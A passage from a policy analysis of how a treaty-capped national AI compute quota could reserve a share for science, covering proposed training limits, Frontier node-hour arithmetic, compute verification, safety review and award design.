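|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

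The loosest training limit is a thousand times the strictest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is about three times the strictest limit and less than a hundredth of the loosest.

Scher and colleagues set their limit so low because they want to halt progress towards superintelligence, and nobody knows at what size a training run becomes dangerous. They also want a margin for improvements in training methods. By one estimate they cite, the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds every year.

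### What the strictest draft would require

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a team could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the team would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Chinese inspectors could therefore stop a project at Oak Ridge that American reviewers had ranked first.

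The draft bans training above 10^24, though its technical body could make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations and medical technology. A lower limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. This limit could affect universities more than the main ban would, because academics often adapt existing models instead of training their own.

Runs that need approval could use only methods on an official list. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. It encourages AI for specific purposes, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. A science share under this treaty could support a model that predicts how proteins fold, but perhaps not even a small study of a new way to train language models.

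A supercomputing centre would come under inspection even if it ran only astronomy simulations. The draft requires governments to declare and monitor any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, and it gives "every supercomputer" as an example. Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the centre's declared jobs. If no method gave them enough confidence, the centre would have to switch off its AI chips.

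The limits could also change during a project. The head of the treaty's technical body could change them immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk, and the United States and China could then agree to keep the change. A team's main training run might therefore become illegal in the second year of a three-year award.

### One million node-hours on Frontier

An INCITE award can reach a million node-hours or more, so it is a useful amount to compare with these limits. Each Frontier node has four MI250X processors, according to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*. AMD (2022), which makes them, gives a top speed of 383 trillion half-precision operations per second for each. A million node-hours at that speed comes to

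4 × (383 × 10^12) × 3,600 × 10^6 ≈ 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Real training runs below the hardware's top speed. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) reports 32 to 38 percent of top speed, with the lowest figure for a model with a trillion parameters. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports around 40 percent. At those rates, a million node-hours would provide about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a team used it all to train one model, the run would use twice the compute allowed under the strictest limit and a five-hundredth of that allowed under the loosest.

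The next table shows how many node-hours a single run would need to reach each limit. The last column assumes 37 percent of top speed.

| Limit (FLOP) | Node-hours at top speed | Node-hours in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1,800 | 4,900 |
| 10^24 | 180,000 | 490,000 |
| 10^25 | 1.8 million | 4.9 million |
| 10^27 | 180 million | 490 million |

The median Frontier award for 2026, 700,000 node-hours, would be enough to exceed the strictest limit, but all of Frontier would need more than five years to reach 10^27 operations. An agency running a science share under the two loosest proposals could therefore ignore the ban on training and watch only for the few runs that needed a licence.

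Frontier's top speed at half precision is about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to a whole machine, Frontier would be too fast to be legal, even though it could not come close to exceeding the same proposal's training limit in a year.

The strictest draft might have blocked one academic project. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model that a team trained on Frontier, mostly in December 2024. The team used 512 nodes in 21 sessions of up to 12 hours each, or at most 129,000 node-hours. Based on the speeds the paper reports, the run took no more than 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That upper limit is about a quarter of the level at which the draft would ban training, but 24 times the level at which the team would have needed approval. The team might not have got approval, because the model used a new design that repeats the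 same layers of calculation, and inspectors could approve only methods already on the list.

### Why simulation needs a different count

Most work on supercomputers doesn't train AI, and the usual conversion from node-hours to FLOP greatly overstates how much arithmetic that work involves. Many simulations need double-precision arithmetic, which uses numbers with more digits. An MI250X does ordinary double-precision arithmetic at an eighth of its top half-precision speed. Many simulations are slower still because the processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

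TOP500's *Frontier* gives results for two standard tests. On Linpack, which suits the processors well, Frontier reached 66 percent of its double-precision peak. On HPCG, which is closer to many real simulations, it reached 0.7 percent. The same million node-hours can therefore stand for very different amounts of arithmetic:

| Use of one million node-hours | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|
| Half precision at top speed | 5.5 × 10^24 |
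| AI training in practice | 2 × 10^24 |
| Ordinary double precision at top speed | 7 × 10^23 |
| Simulation at the HPCG rate | 5 × 10^21 |

This hardly matters under a cap on training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines training as a process that adjusts an AI model's parameters, so an ordinary climate simulation would not count. A national quota on total use would need its own counting rule. If the rule assumed that every job ran AI chips at top speed, a climate team's recorded use could be a thousand times the operations it performed. If the rule counted actual operations, the team would use almost none of its quota, even though it kept the chips from other users for just as long.

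Exempting simulation seems best if the purpose of the quota is to slow AI. The existing competitions could go on allocating node-hours to simulations, which would not count against the AI quota. Enforcing the exemption would require knowing which jobs were really simulations. Scher and colleagues suggest restricting the precision of a chip's arithmetic, so that inspectors can tell AI work from other work. That might suit a machine used only for physics, but many teams now train AI models on the results of their simulations and would need both high- and low-precision arithmetic.

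### What inspectors would need beyond job records

A centre's job records could be the start of "compute accounting", a method described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Under this method, the centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check it, and the centre then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

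How hard this would be depends on the limit. Frontier has about 86 million node-hours a year, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would need at least 180,000 of them. To rule out such a run, Oak Ridge would have to account for 99.8 percent of the machine's time. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, Oak Ridge would not have to account for any of that time, because the whole machine could not complete such a run in a year.

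Checking the register is the difficult part. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning some declared jobs to see whether the results match. Each rerun would use computing time, and governments that distrust each other would need a data centre that both considered secure. Inspectors could also try to identify jobs from measurements such as electricity use, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be hard to do reliably. They think most of the methods they discuss need years of development.

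It is easier for an agency to check its own universities than to check a government that is determined to cheat and has the resources to do it. National laboratories control the machines and have their own staff on site, and most scientists have little to gain from breaking the rules. A declared purpose for every job, the existing records and some random checks might be enough for a domestic quota, but they would probably not satisfy a rival government.

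National supercomputers are also easier to monitor than most AI hardware because their locations are well known. Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring known facilities feasible, since inspectors could have the power cut as a last resort. They warn that enforcement costs more as limits fall and more organisations become able to break them. With a limit of 16 H100s, a government would have to monitor many university clusters as well as a few well-known supercomputers. Whoever ran the science share might then need to pay for inspectors or persuade universities to move their chips to shared centres.

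Metering would not enforce the limits on research methods, because a forbidden experiment might need very little computing. An agency would be more likely to notice one in the proposal, where applicants already have to describe their methods.

### A separate safety review

Either the merit panel or a separate committee could check projects for danger. Biology has a precedent for using a separate committee. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines that followed ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. American universities then set up biosafety committees, which include members from outside the university. These committees decide whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely, and a funder's reviewers judge separately whether it deserves a grant.

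A separate committee for AI would bring knowledge that merit panels lack. Someone who can judge a fusion simulation may know nothing about how AI models acquire dangerous abilities. Merit reviewers also look for large advances, and in AI research a large advance may be what makes the project risky. If safety were just one of the panel's criteria, a high impact score could offset a poor safety score. A committee with a veto would prevent that.

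It is less clear that the committee could make good decisions. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but say nobody can confidently predict these before training. Safety reviewers would have the same difficulty. They might approve nearly everything, or reject whatever looked unfamiliar, which would hurt original work most. Few people have the right expertise, and many of them work for AI companies or compete with the applicants.

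The comparison with biology also has limits, because a biosafety committee can require that a dangerous organism stay in a sealed laboratory, whereas anyone can copy an AI model once the team has published it. Programmes such as the NAIRR pilot require open results, so an AI committee would have to consider publication as well as training. It might approve a run on condition that the team published its findings but kept the model private, and the programme would have to change its openness rules to allow this.

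Biosafety committees usually belong to the university that wants to do the research, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A national committee would be more independent and could apply the same standard to everyone. The centres' managers should not choose its members, because the managers want their machines to produce impressive results.

The review need not cause serious delay if the committee sees only large training runs and research on a published list of sensitive subjects. At least 8 of INCITE's 75 projects for 2026 aim mainly to train large AI models. If the same proportion held among all 142 proposals, the committee would have had about 15 to read. If three reviewers each spent a day on each proposal, the work would take 360 hours, about 8 percent of the rough estimate of hours for INCITE's merit review. They could work while the centres' engineers did the technical review, so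 most applicants would wait no longer than they do now. A separate review therefore seems worth having for this small group of projects, even if its judgements are imperfect.

The NAIRR pilot would be harder to sort because all its projects involve AI. Its sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours would cover about 100 training runs of 500 GPU-hours each. On A100 chips, each run would use at most 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. But under their draft, a large-scale search for the best settings also counts as a training run. If officials treated the 100 runs as a single search, the total could be more than five times that level. An agency would need to publish its rule on such cases before opening a call for proposals, so researchers could tell whether to expect a safety review.

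## How large a science share could be, and how it could be run

Expert panels can rank proposals for Frontier, but the government decided how large the machine would be when it paid for it. Under a cap, someone would have to decide how much computing time companies must give up for science, and a panel of scientists is badly placed to do so. Its members know what another million hours would do for their own fields, but not what a hospital or a software company would lose by giving up those hours. They would also benefit from a larger share for science.

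### Proposals that come close

No published proposal appears to reserve part of a capped national total for science. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about the future of AI, describes national quotas in *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the United States would have a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that the government would sell permits to the highest bidder and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. A university would therefore have to outbid AI companies for a permit.

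AI Futures Project's plan for domestic rules, *How to pace the US frontier*, comes closer to a science share. It would require leading AI companies to devote a minimum share of their computing, perhaps 70 percent, to outside customers. They would also have to devote a minimum share, perhaps 5 percent at first and 25 percent later, to safety research, and publish the code and results. Companies could meet this second minimum by donating computing to AI safety nonprofits. The safety requirement reserves computing for research that benefits the public, but it applies to each company separately and leaves out medicine, physics and the rest of science.

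Other plans limit or redirect computing without mentioning a science share. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes usage quotas among the rules that governments could set. The Institute for Progress would encourage companies to move computing from automated AI research to safety work or new applications once that research became too risky. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on monitoring their models. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the accord sets no amount of computing even for safety research.

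### Percentage, past use or measured need

A fixed percentage is the simplest way to set the share, and companies could plan around it. Earlier pledges and proposals offer little help in choosing the number because none covers science as a whole. Gan notes that OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of the computing it had secured by 2023 for work on controlling superintelligence, and that a group of researchers called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety.

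Whether a given percentage is enough also depends on the size of the quota. Five percent of Plan A's 2032 cap would be 250 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so scientists might struggle to use that much. Five percent of a quota set well below today's use might not cover the work that universities already do.

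The loss to companies also depends on growth. Plan A would let the production of computing power grow fourfold each year. If companies' total computing grew at that rate, giving up 5 percent would set them back by about two weeks. If their quota never grew, they would never make up the loss.

A government could instead base the share on past use, as some emissions schemes do with free permits. The size of the share would then depend heavily on the year it chose. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that public bodies owned about 60 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in 2019 and about 15 percent in 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40 percent to about 80 percent. A government that used the 2019 figure would reserve four times as much as one that used the 2025 figure.

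Ownership is also a poor guide to use, because public machines do a lot of work that has nothing to do with AI and many scientists rent chips from companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing at the end of 2025. Company records may not show how that computing is used, either. Gan reports that Anthropic plans its computing as a single pool, and that its 6 percent estimate relied on rough labels for one week's work.

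Past use reflects how much compute researchers could get rather than how much they could have used well, which is a reason to measure need directly.

### How much computing researchers need

An older CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers suggests that computing is not their main constraint. More of them named talent than computing as important to a project's success and as a limit on which projects they took on. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of computing. But the heaviest users of computing worried about it most. CSET warned that offering large amounts of public computing could widen the gap between heavy and light users.

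Newer evidence shows a serious shortage of computing. In the 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, 85 percent of academic AI researchers had no budget for cloud computing. Canada met less than a third of the requests for GPUs in its 2025 competition. A team can be short of both people and chips, so CSET's result supports funding training and salaries alongside computing, but it is a weak reason to keep the science share small.

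Published papers give some idea of what a typical project uses. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers with enough detail about their hardware, the median set-up had a top speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, the same as four A100 GPUs. Only about 12 percent of the papers that reported how many GPUs they used had nine or more.

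Papers that used more hardware had slightly more influence. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the fifth with the most hardware had 84 to 90 percent of the total capacity but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. After allowing for topic and year, a tenfold increase in hardware went with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. These results favour many modest awards over a few huge ones, but they are weaker evidence about how much compute science needs in total. Only 39 percent of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and the study measured the size of the hardware, not how long it ran. It also could not count projects that nobody attempted for lack of chips.

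A government could estimate the total size of the science share from the number of users. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found that universities had an average of 355 GPUs, mostly A100s, per 1,000 active users. At that rate, 5,000 H100-equivalents (about 16,000 A100s) would serve about 45,000 users.

It could also add up requests. Canadian researchers' GPU requests for 2025 equaled about 3,600 H100s. The United States has far more researchers, and *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) says the NAIRR pilot was probably too small for the whole American research community.

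Both methods are biased, because existing users have adapted to the machines they have and applicants who expect cuts ask for too much. A cap would raise requests further, because researchers who now rent chips would need hours from the science share. The best measure would combine the number of good proposals rejected for lack of hours with the hours that winning teams used.

### Who would set the share, and who would give it up

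That measure will not exist until the competition has run for a year or two, so somebody has to choose the starting percentage without it. A legislature should choose it, because the decision takes computing away from companies and their customers, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. The legislature could set the percentage for five years and let an independent body adjust it by a few percentage points as evidence came in.

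The legislature would also have to decide which commercial uses should shrink. Gan models a similar choice at a single company, which can take extra computing for safety research from its customers or from research that makes AI more capable. Taking it from customers gives them worse service now. Slowing the research delays better models, and the company also has to wait longer to finish that research and use those chips to serve customers.

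Under Gan's main assumptions, half of the company's computing goes to research that makes AI more capable. Taking the hours from customers is then cheaper if customers could use more than about 37 percent of the research chips once the research was finished. If the research uses more than 64 percent of the computing, taking the hours from research is cheaper. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, which would favor taking the hours from research. But that 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be below 64 percent.

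The model uses assumed risks and doesn't cover science in general. Still, a law that cut every company's quota by 5 percent would leave each company to decide what to drop, and most would probably keep the work they expected to earn the most. A government that wanted to slow AI as well as support science would need to require that the hours come from research on more capable AI.

Some people object to giving officials this power at all. Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A, argues that the plan would let a "cadre of elites" choose which research to permit and create profits that exist only because the state limits supply. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the plan creates a central planner for the world. That does not answer the worry about a national agency, whose awards of computing time would be very valuable if companies wanted the same hours. Dividing the share among several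 decision-makers would limit any one group's power.

### How the American machines divide their time

Frontier and Aurora already work this way. Martin (2025), in *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update*, shows how Argonne divides its time.

| Programme | Part of the time | Main purpose | Who makes the awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 60% | High-impact research in any field | Managers of the computing centres |
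| ALCC | 30% | Energy Department priorities | Department officials |
| Discretionary | 10% | Preparation and immediate needs | Centre directors |

The percentages are somewhat flexible. For 2026–27, ALCC could receive between 10 and 30 percent of the time on each of its machines, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). The programmes also send applicants to each other, and the Department of Energy encourages very large ALCC projects to apply to INCITE.

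Fixed parts would stop one kind of research from slowly taking over a science share. Officials could not move all the hours to this year's priorities, and newcomers who need a quick test would not have to compete with a national laboratory. However, the Energy Department's arrangement is less independent than the table suggests, because the department oversees all three parts and now has to approve INCITE's projects. The arrangement also doesn't show how large the share should be, since everything on these machines is already for research.

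The American figures also suggest that scientists would get fewer hours than a percentage share implies. ALCC expected to offer 20 million node-hours on Frontier. If that was its full 30 percent share, the programmes had about 67 million node-hours to divide. Frontier would have 86 million if every node ran all year. Maintenance and gaps between jobs probably explain much of the difference.

### An invented quota of 100,000 chips

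The following example is purely an illustration. The country is imaginary, and the percentages, award sizes and reading times are assumptions.

Suppose a treaty limits the country to 100,000 H100-equivalents. If they run all year, they provide 876 million H100-hours, and a 5 percent science share is 43.8 million of those hours. The agency puts 20 percent of the share into small, fast awards and 60 percent into large awards that panels rank. It keeps the other 20 percent in reserve.

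A small award is 2,500 H100-hours, enough to run one chip for 15 weeks. It provides at most 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the level at which the strictest draft treaty would require approval for a training run. The agency can make about 3,500 of these awards. If 4,000 people apply and an engineer spends half an hour checking each request, the checks take 2,000 hours. If six experts each spent three hours on every request, the reviews would take 72,000 hours.

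For the large awards, the agency first sets aside 4 million H100-hours for one joint training run. At 40 percent of the chips' top speed, the run would use about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. The other 22.3 million hours cover 89 projects, averaging 250,000 hours each. That average is well below a typical award on Frontier. For example, INCITE (2026) gave a team studying the gas between galaxies 470,000 node-hours, equivalent to about 720,000 H100-hours based on half-precision speed.

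If half of the applicants succeed, as at INCITE, 180 teams apply for the 90 large awards, which include the joint run. Six reviewers each spend three hours on every proposal, or 3,240 hours in total. With 60 reviewers, each reads 18 proposals and then attends a two-day meeting, which brings the total to 4,200 hours. This is close to the rough estimate for INCITE.

The reserve of 8.8 million hours is for emergencies, successful appeals and good projects that turn out to need more time. In September the agency offers whatever is left to teams with jobs ready to run.

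The next table keeps the same rules and changes only the size of the share. It assumes one joint training run of the same size in each case.

| Science share | Total H100-hours | Small awards | Other large awards | Hours spent reading large proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8 million | 700 | 5 | 216 |
| 5% | 43.8 million | 3,504 | 89 | 3,240 |
| 10% | 87.6 million | 7,008 | 194 | 7,020 |

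With a science share of 1 percent, the joint run takes three-quarters of the hours for large awards, so the agency has to choose between one big model and about 20 ordinary projects. With a share of 10 percent, there are easily enough hours for both. Reading the proposals then takes about four person-years, which a country could surely manage, so the work of review is little reason to keep the share small.

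These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that no chip is ever idle. If the country lost as much time as Frontier seems to, it would have to cut the awards by almost a quarter.

### When companies apply through universities

A company that wanted some of these hours could pay a professor to apply for them, then provide the data itself and take the finished model. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that public computing may do little more than cover the overheads of private research if companies still own the results. The public would then lose both the hours the government set aside for science and the benefit of the research done with them.

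The temptation is greater for small companies. In the invented country, companies have 832 million H100-hours. A company with a tenth of that has 83 million, nearly twice the entire science share, so it would gain little from an award of 250,000. To a start-up with no hours of its own, the same award could be worth more than all its other assets. The agency should therefore look most carefully at young companies owned by professors, who may also be their companies' academic partners.

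Nagar and Eaves ask whether public computing should serve only people who create public goods, such as knowledge that anyone can use. They suggest that American start-ups may be able to rely on private investors. This argument would be weaker under a cap, because investors' money could not increase the total supply of computing hours. The government could reserve some of the commercial quota for small companies, which would give them less reason to seek hours through a university.

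Auditors could police the rest with the AI Futures Project's rule for safety research. Under that rule, they would check that the company had published its code and results, because it would be hard to judge whether a project was really about safety. A company that used its safety research hours to improve its products would bear the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

A science agency could use the same test. Every team would declare who is paying for the work and who will own the results. If one company would get exclusive rights, the project would have to use that company's hours.

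Some good research cannot be fully open. INCITE's medical model, for instance, is trained on veterans' health records, and publishing everything could expose patients. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold material, case by case. A science agency could allow such exceptions too, but it should publish the reason for each one, since companies would have a strong incentive to seek them.

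### Foreign teams

Foreign researchers led 8 percent of INCITE's projects for 2026. If they led the same proportion of the example's large projects, they would use about 1.8 million hours, or 4 percent of the science share. That seems a fair exchange for good ideas from abroad. But other governments might send their researchers to use this country's hours and save their own.

A reasonable rule would let foreign researchers apply if their own country accepted foreign teams on the same terms. A joint project would use hours from both countries. The treaty would have to state whether computing counts toward the total of the country where the chips are or the country where the team works. Otherwise, each government might leave the project out of its total. The agency could keep a few awards for researchers whose countries have too little computing to offer any in return.

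### AI research that advances the frontier

The science share could speed up AI even if each award were small. Barnett found that many past improvements in AI methods had needed little computing, so caps alone would probably not slow this kind of progress much. One of the 3,500 small projects could find a method that helps every company train stronger models.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict the agency as well as the researcher. It forbids governments to fund, host or publish prohibited AI research, so the agency could break the treaty by awarding computing time to such research.

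Openness makes the problem worse, because anyone can use a published method. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk by starting its safety minimum at about 5 percent, a level it considers tolerable even if all the work made AI more capable. The same reasoning could justify a science share of 5 percent but not one of 25 percent.

Gan's model also suggests that a regulator should find out early to what extent research meant to be safe speeds up AI. In the cases Gan tested, knowing this was more useful than knowing whether safety research was productive. The agency could ask its safety reviewers to record this effect for each project on a sensitive subject. Projects whose main aim is a more capable general model should use the commercial quota instead of the science share, under whatever limits apply to companies.

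### Appeals

Someone who fails to get a small award can apply again the next month and has little need for an appeal, but a team that loses a large award might have no other lawful way to do its work for a year.

Giving every losing team a new panel would be a mistake. If reviewers agreed only as well as telescope referees do, two panels of six would agree on about 70 percent of the winners when half of the proposals succeed. In the example, a second panel using the same standard would therefore accept about 27 of the 90 losing teams, most of them because they got a second chance. At 250,000 hours each, these teams would use 6.75 million hours, more than three-quarters of the reserve.

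The agency should instead accept appeals about specific errors, such as a reviewer who hid a conflict of interest or an engineer who misread a scaling test. Teams would need their scores and reviewers' comments to find such errors, and ALCC already provides these on request. People outside the agency should decide the appeals. The hours for successful appeals have to come from the reserve, since the teams originally awarded time will already have started work. If 30 teams appealed and six won, those six would use 1.5 million hours.
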